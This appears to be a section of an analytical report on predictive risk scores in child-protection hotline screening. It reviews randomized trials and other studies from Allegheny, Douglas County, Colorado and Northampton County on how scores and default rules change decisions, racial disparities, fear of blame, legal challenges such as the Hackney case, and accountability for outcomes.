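Seeing the score early also makes it harder for caseworkers to tell whether a judgment is their own. A caseworker who sees a score of 17 before reading the report may find the report more alarming, and will never know how it would have seemed without the number. If the score comes last, both the caseworker and an observer can see whether it changed anything, as an observer could with the Allegheny screener who denied that scores ever changed a recommendation.

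In Allegheny, screeners rate each referral before they run the score, but supervisors receive the write-up, the recommendation and the score together. The supervisor, who has the authority to decide, therefore never has to form a view without seeing the score. The county could hide the score until the supervisor has entered a provisional decision. This would take a few seconds and would show how often the score changes the outcome, but supervisors who have just entered a decision may be reluctant to change it.

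A better test would give staff old referrals, with errors planted in some of the scores, and choose at random whether the score appears before or after a first decision. Workers who disagree because of what they know and workers who are defending a decision should then behave differently:

| Situation | Workers using what they know | Workers defending a decision |
|---|---|---|
| A high score contradicts their view, and some of these scores contain a planted error | They reject the faulty scores more often than the sound ones | They reject both about equally |
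| A score agrees with their view but counts a father who has no contact with the child | They notice and discount it | They let it pass |
| The score appears before they have formed a view | Their decisions stay much the same | Their decisions move closer to the score |

A result in the last row could have two explanations. Decisions might move closer to an early score because workers had no position to defend, or because workers who would have been right without the score followed it. Since these are old referrals, the agency would know what later happened to many of the children and could check whether the changed decisions were better or worse. The check would be imperfect because an investigation at the time may have affected the outcome.

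## How much the score changes decisions when workers keep the final say

Researchers saw only two decisions change in 41 Douglas County meetings where the score was advisory, but this count may miss some of the score's effect. A score can also affect which facts a team discusses, and so which families it picks, without anyone visibly changing their mind. To detect such effects, researchers have to compare many decisions made with a score against similar decisions made without one. They have done this in four counties where the score is advisory, and in Allegheny County, where it also sets defaults.

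### Different families, but no more investigations

The trial in *Better Together?* ran for 17 months from November 2020 in one of Colorado's largest counties. It covered 4,681 children in 2,832 referrals. When a family was first reported, software randomly assigned its scores to be visible to teams or hidden, and the assignment stayed the same if the family was reported again. Managers encouraged teams to look at the score but didn't require it. Teams recorded the score in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

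Teams investigated about 30% of children whether or not they had access to the score, and access didn't make them more likely to investigate children with high scores. But it did change which families they chose. Caseworkers found an injury on 6% of the children whom teams chose to investigate without the score, and on 11% of those chosen when the team could see it. Caseworkers didn't normally see the score themselves, so they probably didn't find more injuries just by looking harder.

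When scores were available, children later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. An earlier version of the paper reported a 29% fall. The injury result is only marginally significant (p = 0.068), but all six kinds of hospital visit that the researchers counted became less common, and a combined index of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Children whose scores failed to load when a team tried to open them did no better than the comparison group, which suggests that the score itself caused the improvement.

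In an earlier draft, teams with access to the score seemed slightly less inclined to investigate high-scoring families than teams without it, as if they were reacting against the tool. The researchers traced this result to 544 children whose referrals went to overflow meetings, where nobody opened the score. They dropped these children from the analysis and now treat the earlier result as a statistical anomaly.

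Nearly all the benefit came from referrals that teams found difficult. When a team's notes contained a question mark or a word such as "unclear", access to the score reduced the harm index by about 0.10 standard deviations. For other referrals, the effect was close to zero. This fits what Allegheny's staff said about using the score when they were undecided. A team that hasn't made up its mind can be influenced by the score and still feel that the decision is its own.

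The researchers also estimated what would have happened under a stricter rule, with the agency simply investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed in the rule's favour that no child would have been worse off if the agency had closed a referral that the teams investigated. Even so, the teams that had the score did at least as well, although the difference was within the margin of error.

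Investigating every child with a score of 20 by default would probably have added little for teams that could see the scores, since they were already avoiding most of the harmful closures. An agency may therefore get much of the benefit of a default just by showing staff the score, though this estimate is based on the small number of children who scored 20.

Rhema Vaithianathan's research centre built the tool, and she and Emily Putnam-Hornstein lead the research programme that includes the trial. The researchers registered the six kinds of hospital visit in advance and got the records from the state's hospital association, which made it harder for their hopes for the tool to affect the results.

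### Access by team and by time of day

Fitzpatrick and colleagues ran the larger trial in Douglas County that produced the meeting transcripts. According to *Better Together?*, they found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates, but the trial couldn't reliably detect effects on children. The pandemic disrupted it, and its method of assigning scores also caused a problem. The county assigned access to a team for the day, not to a family for the whole trial, so a family that people reported repeatedly could end up in both groups. If each team had an even chance of seeing scores (an invented figure), the chance that a family with three referrals would have its score shown at least once is:

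1 − 0.5³ ≈ 88%

This design can still measure how the score affects the immediate decision. It is much less useful for measuring how the score affects what happens to the child later, because all but a few frequently reported families have their score shown at least once.

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) uses a software limitation in a large county in the western United States. After the county introduced a score in December 2021, the system could display it in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Each team had an hour for up to four referrals. The county told the supervisors who led the meetings to treat the score as extra information and otherwise deliberate as before.

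The researchers conclude that access to the score reduced investigations of low-risk families, and that the effect faded over time. One sentence in their results has this backwards and refers to "increasing screening rates for very low and low risk referrals". Their tables support the conclusion. With all the statistical controls included, having the score available changed the chance of an investigation as follows:

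| Risk category | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Very low | −3.7 |
| Low | −4.0 |
| Medium | −2.2 |
| High | +4.8 |
| Very high | +1.6 |

These changes are small, and the change for very low risk is not statistically significant in this version of the analysis, though it is in simpler versions.

The tables give less support to the paper's conclusion that the score moved families towards informal assessments, the milder of the county's two responses. For very-low-risk families, informal assessments fell by 4.9 points and formal investigations rose by 1.2, which together make up the 3.7-point drop. On these figures, the score reduced the use of the milder response for these families.

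A bigger problem is that the raw figures show the opposite. After the launch, morning teams, which could see the score, investigated 48% of children, while afternoon teams investigated 37%, although the average risk score was the same. Morning teams may always have investigated more, since they heard a different mix of reports. The abstract describes a "difference-in-differences" design, which would account for this by measuring how the gap between morning and afternoon changed after the launch. But the county's timestamps were too unreliable to show which earlier meetings were in the morning, and the researchers acknowledge in the discussion that they couldn't use this design. The estimates therefore depend heavily on statistical adjustments and deserve much less weight than the randomized trials.

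The researchers report that the effects weakened even as teams consulted the score more often. Teams may have started to ignore the scores, or the model may have become less accurate. Teams may also have learned to anticipate the scores. In that case the tool would still influence them, in the afternoon too, and a comparison between morning and afternoon would not show this.

The colours on the screen seem to have had a small effect of their own. Teams investigated more often when a family's predicted risk crossed from "high", shown in orange, to "very high", shown in red, although nobody had told them that red meant they should investigate. Most of the other boundaries between categories made no difference.

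Haim and Vaithianathan see a dilemma for agencies, because staff may come to disregard an advisory score, but getting them to rely on it may require a rule. One option they raise is to investigate every high-risk referral unless the team overrides that default and gives reasons. Allegheny has had a version of this rule since 2016. Vaithianathan led the team that built Allegheny's score.

### A score for supervisors in Northampton County

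An advisory score had a larger effect in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, where supervisors used it to decide which cases needed closer scrutiny. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomized evaluation of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual case records. Access to the score increased foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, but changed little for lower-risk children. Access also reduced later referrals for maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

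Supervisors who kept full discretion still moved their decisions towards the children the model ranked highest. The Colorado screening teams did not, but they were making a different kind of decision. A screening team has to decide whether the current allegation justifies an investigation. A long-range prediction is better suited to helping a supervisor decide how much attention an open case needs.

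The fall in later referrals is encouraging, but the rise in placements makes it hard to interpret. Some children may have had fewer referrals because services helped their families, and others because they no longer lived at home. If the score predicts removal, as Allegheny's does, the rise in placements also makes the concern in C6 about self-confirming predictions more pressing.

### Allegheny before and after the default

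Allegheny's hotline staff all got the score at the same time, so researchers have mostly compared decisions before and after the August 2016 launch. The county commissioned an early comparison, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019). It used an interrupted time series, in which analysts project the earlier trend forward and check whether decisions depart from it after the launch.

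According to Cheng and colleagues' summary of the results, decisions to investigate became more accurate, judged by what later happened to the children, but decisions to close referrals may have become slightly less accurate. The overall share of children whom staff screened in did not fall. The racial gap in investigations narrowed, but the racial gap in accuracy may have widened.

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found a much clearer change after the county introduced the second version. Staff became substantially more likely to investigate children under the high-risk protocol, but the share of investigated children whose families the county then accepted for services fell by 8 percentage points. Other policy changes must account for some of this decline, because the share also fell among the serious reports that the law requires the county to investigate, where the score plays no part in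 screening. The default may also have led caseworkers to investigate more families who turned out not to need help.

Comparing families just above and just below the protocol's threshold avoids most of these problems. Rittenhouse, Simon and a co-author use this method, called a regression discontinuity design, in *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* to study how investigations affect children. In the two months after the referral, children just above the threshold had fewer injuries and more preventive health care than those just below it. Investigations also made parents more likely to go to jail. The researchers attribute the better health to the investigation itself, not to removals or parents' contact with the courts.

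Children's health would be unlikely to change at that threshold unless the default had led to investigations of families whom supervisors would otherwise have left alone. For those families, the software's rule probably decided whether an investigation took place. The default may therefore have protected children in the same cases where it weakened the supervisor's influence. If so, workers' ownership of decisions and children's safety do not always go together.

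The display, the preselected outcome and the paperwork all change at the threshold, so comparing calls on either side of it measures the combined effect of all three changes. The comparison can't show whether supervisors found the label persuasive, wanted to avoid the paperwork or worried about managers.

### Race: two findings that seem to conflict

Cheng and colleagues found that workers reduced the racial disparities that Allegheny's algorithm would have produced on its own. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) found that the algorithm reduced disparities in the workers' decisions. The first finding seems to support giving workers more discretion, and the second giving them less.

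Cheng and colleagues compared actual decisions with an imaginary policy under which the software investigated every child with a score of 15 or more and closed the rest. They used records of 47,746 Black and white children, counting a child again for each new referral, from August 2016 to May 2018. They also calculated the gap in the 19 months before the launch:

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
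|---|---|---|---|
| The score alone (imaginary) | 71.0% | 50.9% | 20 points |
| Staff with the score | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |
| Staff before the score | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11 points |

Staff departed from the imaginary policy in both directions. They closed some referrals that it would have investigated and investigated some that it would have closed:

Black children: 71.0 − 22.3 + 13.1 = 61.8%

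White children: 50.9 − 17.6 + 19.5 = 52.8%

(The 19.5 is calculated from the paper's totals, which are inconsistent with the 29.5 given in its text.) Staff's changes increased the number of white children and reduced the number of Black children.

Most of the staff who discussed the racial gap said they weren't trying to narrow it. Four screeners and three supervisors said they didn't base decisions on a family's race, and one supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome". But nine of the 13 thought the score was too high for families with long records in public systems and too low for families without them. One screener wanted to close a referral with a score of 20 because the child was already in custody, so an investigation would serve no purpose. Black families in the county tend to have more public-system records, so discounting those records narrows the racial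 gap even when staff don't consider race. Five screeners did consider race and tried to allow for bias in who gets reported.

Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison is "purely theoretical" because the county never intended the software to decide alone. That is true, but a hypothetical policy is still a reasonable way to measure what the staff contribute. The cut-off of 15 matters more, since it produces nearly the largest gap of any cut-off from 10 to 20, although staff had the smaller gap at every cut-off the researchers tried.

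The data also needed correcting, and the county sent the researchers an updated dataset in April 2022. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) used it to repeat the whole analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*. The main findings held, but some minor results changed, including the rise in investigations after the launch. The higher rates for both groups in the second row of the table are therefore uncertain.

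### Comparing staff with their own past

Rittenhouse and colleagues compared staff's actual decisions before and after the score's launch. They studied 79,725 general protective services referrals from January 2010 to September 2019, excluding families with open cases. Before the launch, a referral involving a Black child was 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than one involving only white children. The gap was 3.3 points smaller afterwards.

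Most of the change came from referrals with high scores. Among those scoring 18 to 20, many of which fell under the high-risk protocol, the 9.2-point gap shrank by 6.0 points. The gap in removals within three months also narrowed by 1.7 points, using reports the county must always investigate as a comparison group, though that estimate is only marginally significant.

The gap seems to have narrowed partly because staff investigated more high-risk white families. The share of referrals that staff closed and that led to a removal within six months fell by 22% for white children and 11% for Black children. But among high-scoring families of both races, the default also led to more investigations that were not followed by a removal. Whether these extra investigations were harmful depends on whether the families got help or only a frightening visit.

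Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the AFST under contract and still work with the county, as the paper discloses. The study also can't rule out the effects of every other change around August 2016. But the effect was strongest among high-scoring referrals, so another explanation would also have to apply mainly to those families, which makes it less likely. Across all referrals, the gap dropped sharply in the year of the launch and then partly returned, but among high-scoring referrals the improvement lasted.

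The researchers also report that racial gaps became more alike across 29 screeners, and suggest that the tool narrowed the largest gaps. This evidence is weaker because a screener needed only 20 calls in each period to be included. If ten of those calls were about Black families and ten about white families, and each had a 50% chance of being investigated, a gap of 20 percentage points could easily arise at random.

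### How both can be true

Cheng and colleagues compared the staff's decisions with those of the software alone, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared the same staff's decisions with their own earlier ones. The gap narrowed after the score was introduced in both studies, and in the first it fell from 11 points to 9. The studies' numbers differ because one counts children and the other counts referrals, and they cover different years.

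It may still seem odd that a score with a 20-point gap could shrink an 11-point one. The explanation is that a racial gap has two sources: more families in one group may have high scores, and staff may treat families with the same score differently. An invented example separates them. Suppose that 40 of every 100 Black families and 20 of every 100 white families have high scores, and that staff always investigate 40% of the rest. Before the tool, staff investigate 70% of high-scoring Black families but only 55% of high-scoring white ones. A default then raises both to 75%:

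| Who decides | Black families investigated | White families investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 28 + 24 = 52 | 11 + 32 = 43 | 9 |
| Staff with the default | 30 + 24 = 54 | 15 + 32 = 47 | 7 |
| The score alone | 40 + 0 = 40 | 20 + 0 = 20 | 20 |

The default removes the unequal treatment of families with the same score. Staff prevent most of the gap that the scores alone would create by still investigating many low-scoring families and closing some high-scoring referrals. The gap would be larger without the default or without staff discretion.

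The Colorado trial in *Better Together?* fits this account, though it has far less data. When teams couldn't see scores, Black children with below-average scores were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores. The rates were about the same when teams could see the scores. The 60-point figure is very uncertain because the trial included only 170 Black children, with as few as 23 in some of the groups compared. The researchers also estimated that following the score alone would have led to significantly more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children than teams working without it did.

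Neither Allegheny finding shows how much discretion staff should have. A smaller racial gap in investigation rates can come from investigating fewer Black families or more white ones, and it is an improvement only if those decisions were better for the children.

### The measured change under each rule

| Study | Rule | Who sees the score | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Better Together?*, Colorado | Advisory | Screening teams | Same number of investigations, but of different families; 21% fewer injury admissions |
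| Fitzpatrick and colleagues, Douglas County | Advisory | Screening teams | Slightly shorter discussions; some change in investigation rates |
| Haim and Vaithianathan, western county | Advisory | Morning screening teams | Slightly fewer investigations of low-risk families; the effect faded |
| Baron and colleagues, Northampton County | Advisory | Supervisors | More placements and services for the highest-risk children; fewer later referrals |
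| Rittenhouse and colleagues, Allegheny County | Default at high scores, and at low ones from 2018 | Screeners and supervisors | Racial gap in investigations 3.3 points smaller, mainly because of high scores |
| Rittenhouse, Simon and a co-author, Allegheny County | Default above a threshold | Screeners and supervisors | Fewer injuries and more preventive care just above the threshold |

Northampton's supervisors moved towards the score even though it was advisory, so the table doesn't show that only defaults move decisions. The counties also differ in much more than their rules. In Allegheny one supervisor makes each final decision, sometimes after talking it over with colleagues, while Colorado's teams discuss each referral and decide together. The models use different records, and Northampton's supervisors weren't making the same decision as hotline staff. Any of these differences could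 explain what looks like the effect of a default.

None of these trials randomized the override rule. To do so, an agency could show every supervisor the same scores but have the software preselect an investigation for only a random half of the high-scoring families. Allegheny's threshold is the nearest substitute, but it can show the effect only for families scoring near 18. It can't show how many referrals supervisors would close at a score of 20 if the software hadn't preselected an investigation.

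## Answering for the decision when a child is harmed or a family objects

The trials measured how scores affected investigations and children, but they provide little evidence about what happens to a supervisor whose decision turns out badly. A supervisor who closes a referral with a score of 19 may have to explain that decision months later to people who already know what happened to the child. Expecting to have to explain it can change what the supervisor decides.

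### Who hears about each mistake

Screening staff can err by closing a referral about a child who is in danger or by investigating a family without good reason.

Many children left in danger never come to the agency's attention again. The cases that do surface can be terrible, and people then go back to the hotline's files. After two adopted young people died in Iowa, Iowa DHS (2017) published a review focused on how the state takes and assesses reports. People had reported maltreatment of both since their adoptions.

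Lawsuits may follow, and they can name individual workers. *Emily Lee v. County of Chester* (Kearney, 2025) is a federal suit over a 12-year-old Pennsylvania girl who died in May 2024 after her father and his partner allegedly starved and tortured her for years. *Pa. Agencies Escape Suit Over Child's Fatal Abuse, For Now* (D'Annunzio, 2025) reports that, in what appears to be the same case, the court dismissed several child welfare agencies and officials from the suit but allowed the plaintiff to refile against officials as individuals. In June 2026, WPXI's *11 Investigates* (2026) reported a suit against Allegheny County's human services department and two caseworkers. The plaintiffs say that caseworkers knew their foster father was sexually abusing them and did nothing. These suits aren't evidence about risk scores.

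Few people learn that an investigation was needless. The parents know, and the caseworker usually works it out, but the parents have no easy way to learn who at the hotline approved the visit. Caseworkers sometimes complain to supervisors, though the complaint may never be recorded. Pennsylvania limits how long unfounded reports can be kept, which protects the family but also removes much of the evidence that anyone made a mistake. Even while the report is on file, a visit that found nothing can look like reasonable caution.

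### What a high score adds to the file

A high score puts a dated warning in the record. If an Allegheny supervisor closes a referral under the high-risk protocol, the county has the flag, the supervisor's decision and a written reason for overriding the software. Someone who reads this after a child is hurt will see that the supervisor rejected a warning, but won't see the other flagged referrals that supervisors closed without anything terrible happening.

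If the supervisor follows the flag and the investigation finds nothing, the record shows only that the supervisor followed the protocol.

Some simple arithmetic shows how this could affect a decision. Suppose a supervisor investigates whenever the expected cost of closing the referral is higher than the expected cost of investigating. If *p* is the chance that the child is in danger, the supervisor should investigate when:

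*p* × cost of missing a child in danger > (1 − *p*) × cost of a needless investigation

*p* > cost of a needless investigation ÷ (cost of a needless investigation + cost of a miss)

Suppose that, for children and families, a miss is ten times as bad as a needless investigation. For the supervisor's own career it might be 100 times as bad, or 200 times if the file contains a warning that the supervisor rejected. (All these numbers are invented.) The supervisor would then investigate at these levels of danger:

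| What the supervisor considers | Calculation | Investigate above |
|---|---|---|
| Children and families | 1 ÷ (1 + 10) | 9% |
| Own career, no warning on file | 1 ÷ (1 + 100) | 1% |
| Own career, warning on file | 1 ÷ (1 + 200) | 0.5% |

A truant teenager's 3% chance of being in danger would be below the first threshold and well above the other two. A supervisor thinking only about blame would send an investigator even without a score. The score would matter more for families with an even lower chance of danger.

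Real supervisors are clearly less fearful of blame than this. Supervisors in Allegheny often overrode the flag, and seeing the scores didn't make Colorado's teams more likely to investigate high-scoring children. Fear of blame is more likely to affect decisions in close cases, where a supervisor has no strong view.

### What investigators say about blame

In 45- to 90-minute interviews for *It's the Only System We've Got* (Copeland, 2021), 18 investigative caseworkers in four urban counties described how they decide whether maltreatment has occurred. They investigate families after the hotline has screened a referral in, so their decision differs from a call screener's.

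Caseworkers were especially afraid of missing something when a child known to the department had died, and they then often took preventive steps "just in case". Julia kept a closer watch on a family although the assessment tools suggested that the child could go home. Dana worried that a small detail she overlooked now "might make a huge impact in a year". Seven caseworkers felt that supervisors and other agencies pushed them to use drug tests, often when they saw no prominent sign that a child was unsafe.

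Copeland writes that caseworkers who fail to keep a child safe may be blamed, lose their jobs or even go to prison. This is Copeland's own summary, and the article doesn't report how often any of these things happened. The participants were a convenience sample, and Copeland is a strong critic of the child welfare system. But the caseworkers describe being intrusive as the safer choice, which fits the unequal risks well.

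A caseworker named Aida saw the same fear in people who call the hotline. She said professionals required by law to report suspected abuse worry that they will be liable "if something happens", so they report "whatever". Allegheny's risk model counts past referrals, so a teacher who reports a family mainly for self-protection may help raise the family's score the next time somebody calls.

Two of Copeland's interviewees, Dana and Corey, complained that a family's history could inflate its risk assessment. Corey called this "very unfair". They were probably talking about Structured Decision Making, which the caseworkers often mentioned, so their complaint is weak evidence about how a predictive score affects fear of blame.

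### Fear among workers who use a score

Allegheny's hotline staff report a fear connected with their risk score, mostly about managers who track overrides. A supervisor could have this worry during routine work, without thinking about a child's death.

The Douglas County caseworker who felt uncomfortable closing a referral with a score of 20 comes closer to showing fear of a bad outcome, which could equally be fear of blame or concern for the child.

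To separate the two motives, an agency could promise a random half of its supervisors that no reviewer would see the score attached to their decisions. If those supervisors closed more high-scoring referrals than the others, fear of the record would be the likely reason for the difference. Interviews can't easily settle this, because few people would tell a researcher that they had sent an investigator to protect themselves.

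### Who can see the score afterwards

Allegheny's 2019 policy kept the score from caseworkers and courts, and New York doesn't tell families or their lawyers when its algorithm has selected their case. This secrecy seems to be normal. Anjana Samant, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, told the ABA Journal in *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* that the organisation knew of no agency that gives the score to investigated parents or their lawyers.

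In the same article, Richard Wexler, who runs a group critical of child removals, complained that agencies list the data they use but not how much each item counts. That is unfair to Allegheny, which has published its model's weights, but a parent can do little with 126 weights without knowing which records the software counted. The Allegheny tool also has no mechanism for amending past data, according to the MacArthur Foundation's summary of an analysis by the ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, both of which the foundation funds. A mother who learned that the software had counted a stranger's jail record might still struggle to get it removed.

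After a child's death, Allegheny's own reviewers could presumably find the score, but they would need the one the supervisor saw when deciding. If the decision came before the county fixed its software fault, recalculating the score from the correct records could mislead them. A reviewer might get a 19 and wrongly conclude that the supervisor had ignored a warning, when the supervisor had seen a 12.

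How reviewers use the score depends on the purpose of the review. After five children died in Maine in June 2021, the state commissioned a review from Collaborative Safety and a partner organisation, asking for lessons about the system rather than "an allocation of blame". Reviewers with that aim could treat an override of the score as a clue about why the decision seemed reasonable at the time. Such a review is still hard on staff. Garcia (2022), in *Almost everything else goes to the wayside*, recommends giving caseworkers who handle a child's death time to prepare and fewer other cases.

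### The Hackneys and the Justice Department

The best-known legal dispute about the Allegheny score concerns Andrew and Lauren Hackney, a couple with disabilities whose daughter went into hospital in October 2021 with dehydration and malnutrition. The county took the baby into foster care the following month. According to Youth Today, the Hackneys and their lawyer believe the tool may have flagged them because of their disabilities.

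Their lawyer, Robin Frank, complained to the US Justice Department in October 2022. An Associated Press report carried by WESA (2023) described the department's interest in the algorithm as a significant turn towards possible legal consequences. Frank told ABA Journal that the department had formally opened an investigation in February 2023, and that she had filed or helped with similar complaints for two other families. The department declined to comment.

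The central question is whether such tools violate the Americans with Disabilities Act, which bars state and local governments from discriminating on the basis of disability. Robyn Powell, a law professor, argues that the act prohibits screening criteria that pick out disabled people. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who helped build the Allegheny tool, replied that she knew of no child welfare risk assessment, computerised or manual, that ignores parents' mental health and substance use. Her reply answers the charge that the tool is unusual well, but a common practice can still be unlawful.

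The Hackneys also sued in a Pennsylvania court on 29 February 2024. They named the county, three caseworkers and three supervisors, according to WPXI's *Couple files lawsuit, alleges CYF took their daughter*. The suit is about what these people did, as described by Ward (2024) in *Intellectually disabled parents sue Allegheny County CYF for taking away their baby*. For example, it alleges that a caseworker recorded two or three feedings a day when the family was feeding the baby six to nine times. It also accuses the agency of misleading testimony, withholding services and ignoring court orders. Neither news report mentions the risk score. It is unclear whether the federal inquiry or the lawsuit was still open in late 2026.

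According to Ward's account, the state's hotline passed the referral to the county on 10 November 2021, and a caseworker started the investigation five days later. That is too slow for the most serious class of report, so this was probably a general protective services referral, which the hotline would have had to score. The baby was young enough for a compulsory field screen, so someone would probably have visited the family whatever the score was. A high score could still have made a full investigation more likely.

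Frank also says that when the Hackneys asked a caseworker how to get their daughter back, the caseworker answered, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." If the county was following its 2019 policy, that caseworker had no access to the score. The caseworker may have guessed the score or heard it from someone at the hotline, or the Hackneys may have misremembered the conversation. If the account is accurate, the caseworker used the score to settle a question about the family's future, which it was never meant to do, and declined to answer for the agency's decision.

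### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how, when an automated system fails, people can blame someone who had little control over it. As EPIC explains the term, a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, while a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator. Airline pilots are a standard example, because people kept blaming them for accidents as automated systems took over more of the flying.

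A screening decision fits the idea only if the worker had little control over the outcome but is still blamed for it, and the blame draws attention away from the software or the agency that chose it.

A supervisor who closes a flagged referral fails the first test because they deliberately overruled the software's recommendation. If the child is later hurt, blaming the supervisor may be unfair, since the decision could have been reasonable given what they knew, but they did control the outcome.

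The low-risk protocol is a better fit. Suppose the software selects closure for a family with a score of 5, the supervisor agrees after six minutes, and one of the children is badly injured a month later. The county could truthfully say that a human made the final decision. But the supervisor could have overridden the closure, apparently without writing a reason, so the main limits on their control were time and their trust in the score. The supervisor could also cite the protocol in their own defence, which would give them partial protection.

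The caseworker who visits a family because of a high score has the least control of all. The parents may blame her for a decision she had no part in and can't explain. A hidden score makes that conversation harder, but the same thing can happen without any software. Susan, one of Copeland's interviewees, had to tell a mother that her newborn twins weren't leaving the hospital with her, after Susan's supervisor had decided to take them into care. Susan recalled thinking, "I hate this."

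The Hackneys' lawsuit names individual workers, although the public controversy was about an algorithm. The workers are accused of things they could control, such as what they wrote in their notes and what they told a judge. The suit therefore does not seem to be an example of a moral crumple zone, in which people are blamed for the failures of a system they had little control over.

There is also no well-documented case of an agency, court or fatality review blaming a worker for overriding a risk score. The crumple zone is therefore a reasonable warning about how workers might be blamed, but there is little evidence so far that this has happened at the hotline.

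However, agencies use their staff's authority to decide as a defence against criticism of their software. According to Defector, New York's Administration for Children's Services says its algorithms need no public oversight because they only prioritise cases for staff to review. Putnam-Hornstein defended the tools to ABA Journal by calling the score "advisory only", a description that omits Allegheny's defaults. If the software goes unexamined because a human has the final say, that person will have to answer for its mistakes as well as their own.

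### Whether a human decision-maker helps families object

A good argument for having a person answer for the final decision is that the family then has someone to question. A lawyer can ask a caseworker why the notes record three feedings a day, and a judge can decide whom to believe. If a score alone settled the matter, the parents would have to challenge a statistical model, which is expensive and rarely shows what happened in one home. On this view, answering for a decision is uncomfortable for workers because it opens their judgment to challenge, as it is meant to.

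Copeland doubts that workers' judgment is an adequate check, because both the data and the caseworker can be biased. That is a reason to add checks, but removing the worker would leave only the biased data.

The argument depends on families being able to object safely, and Copeland's interviews suggest that they often can't. Seven caseworkers said that suspected cases often escalate for reasons beyond the original allegation, such as parents' resistance. Derek, a caseworker, described a young mother who spoke little English, didn't understand why officials had come and wouldn't let them in. The department treated each refusal as further evidence that she was uncooperative, and eventually took her children. Derek thought that more patience could have prevented the removal.

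The family also has to reach the right person. The parents meet the caseworker, but the hotline supervisor approved the investigation, perhaps because of a score that neither the parents nor the caseworker has seen. Although the parents can dispute what the caseworker found in their home, they can't dispute a record if they don't know the software used it.

An agency could fix part of this by giving the family's lawyer the score and the main records behind it once a case reaches court. The judge wouldn't need to see them unless the lawyer raised them, which would largely address Allegheny's concern about stigma. The lawyer could then ask the supervisor whether a mistaken record had influenced the decision. Supervisors might dislike the extra scrutiny, but they would have to explain the calls they send for investigation as well as the ones they screen out.
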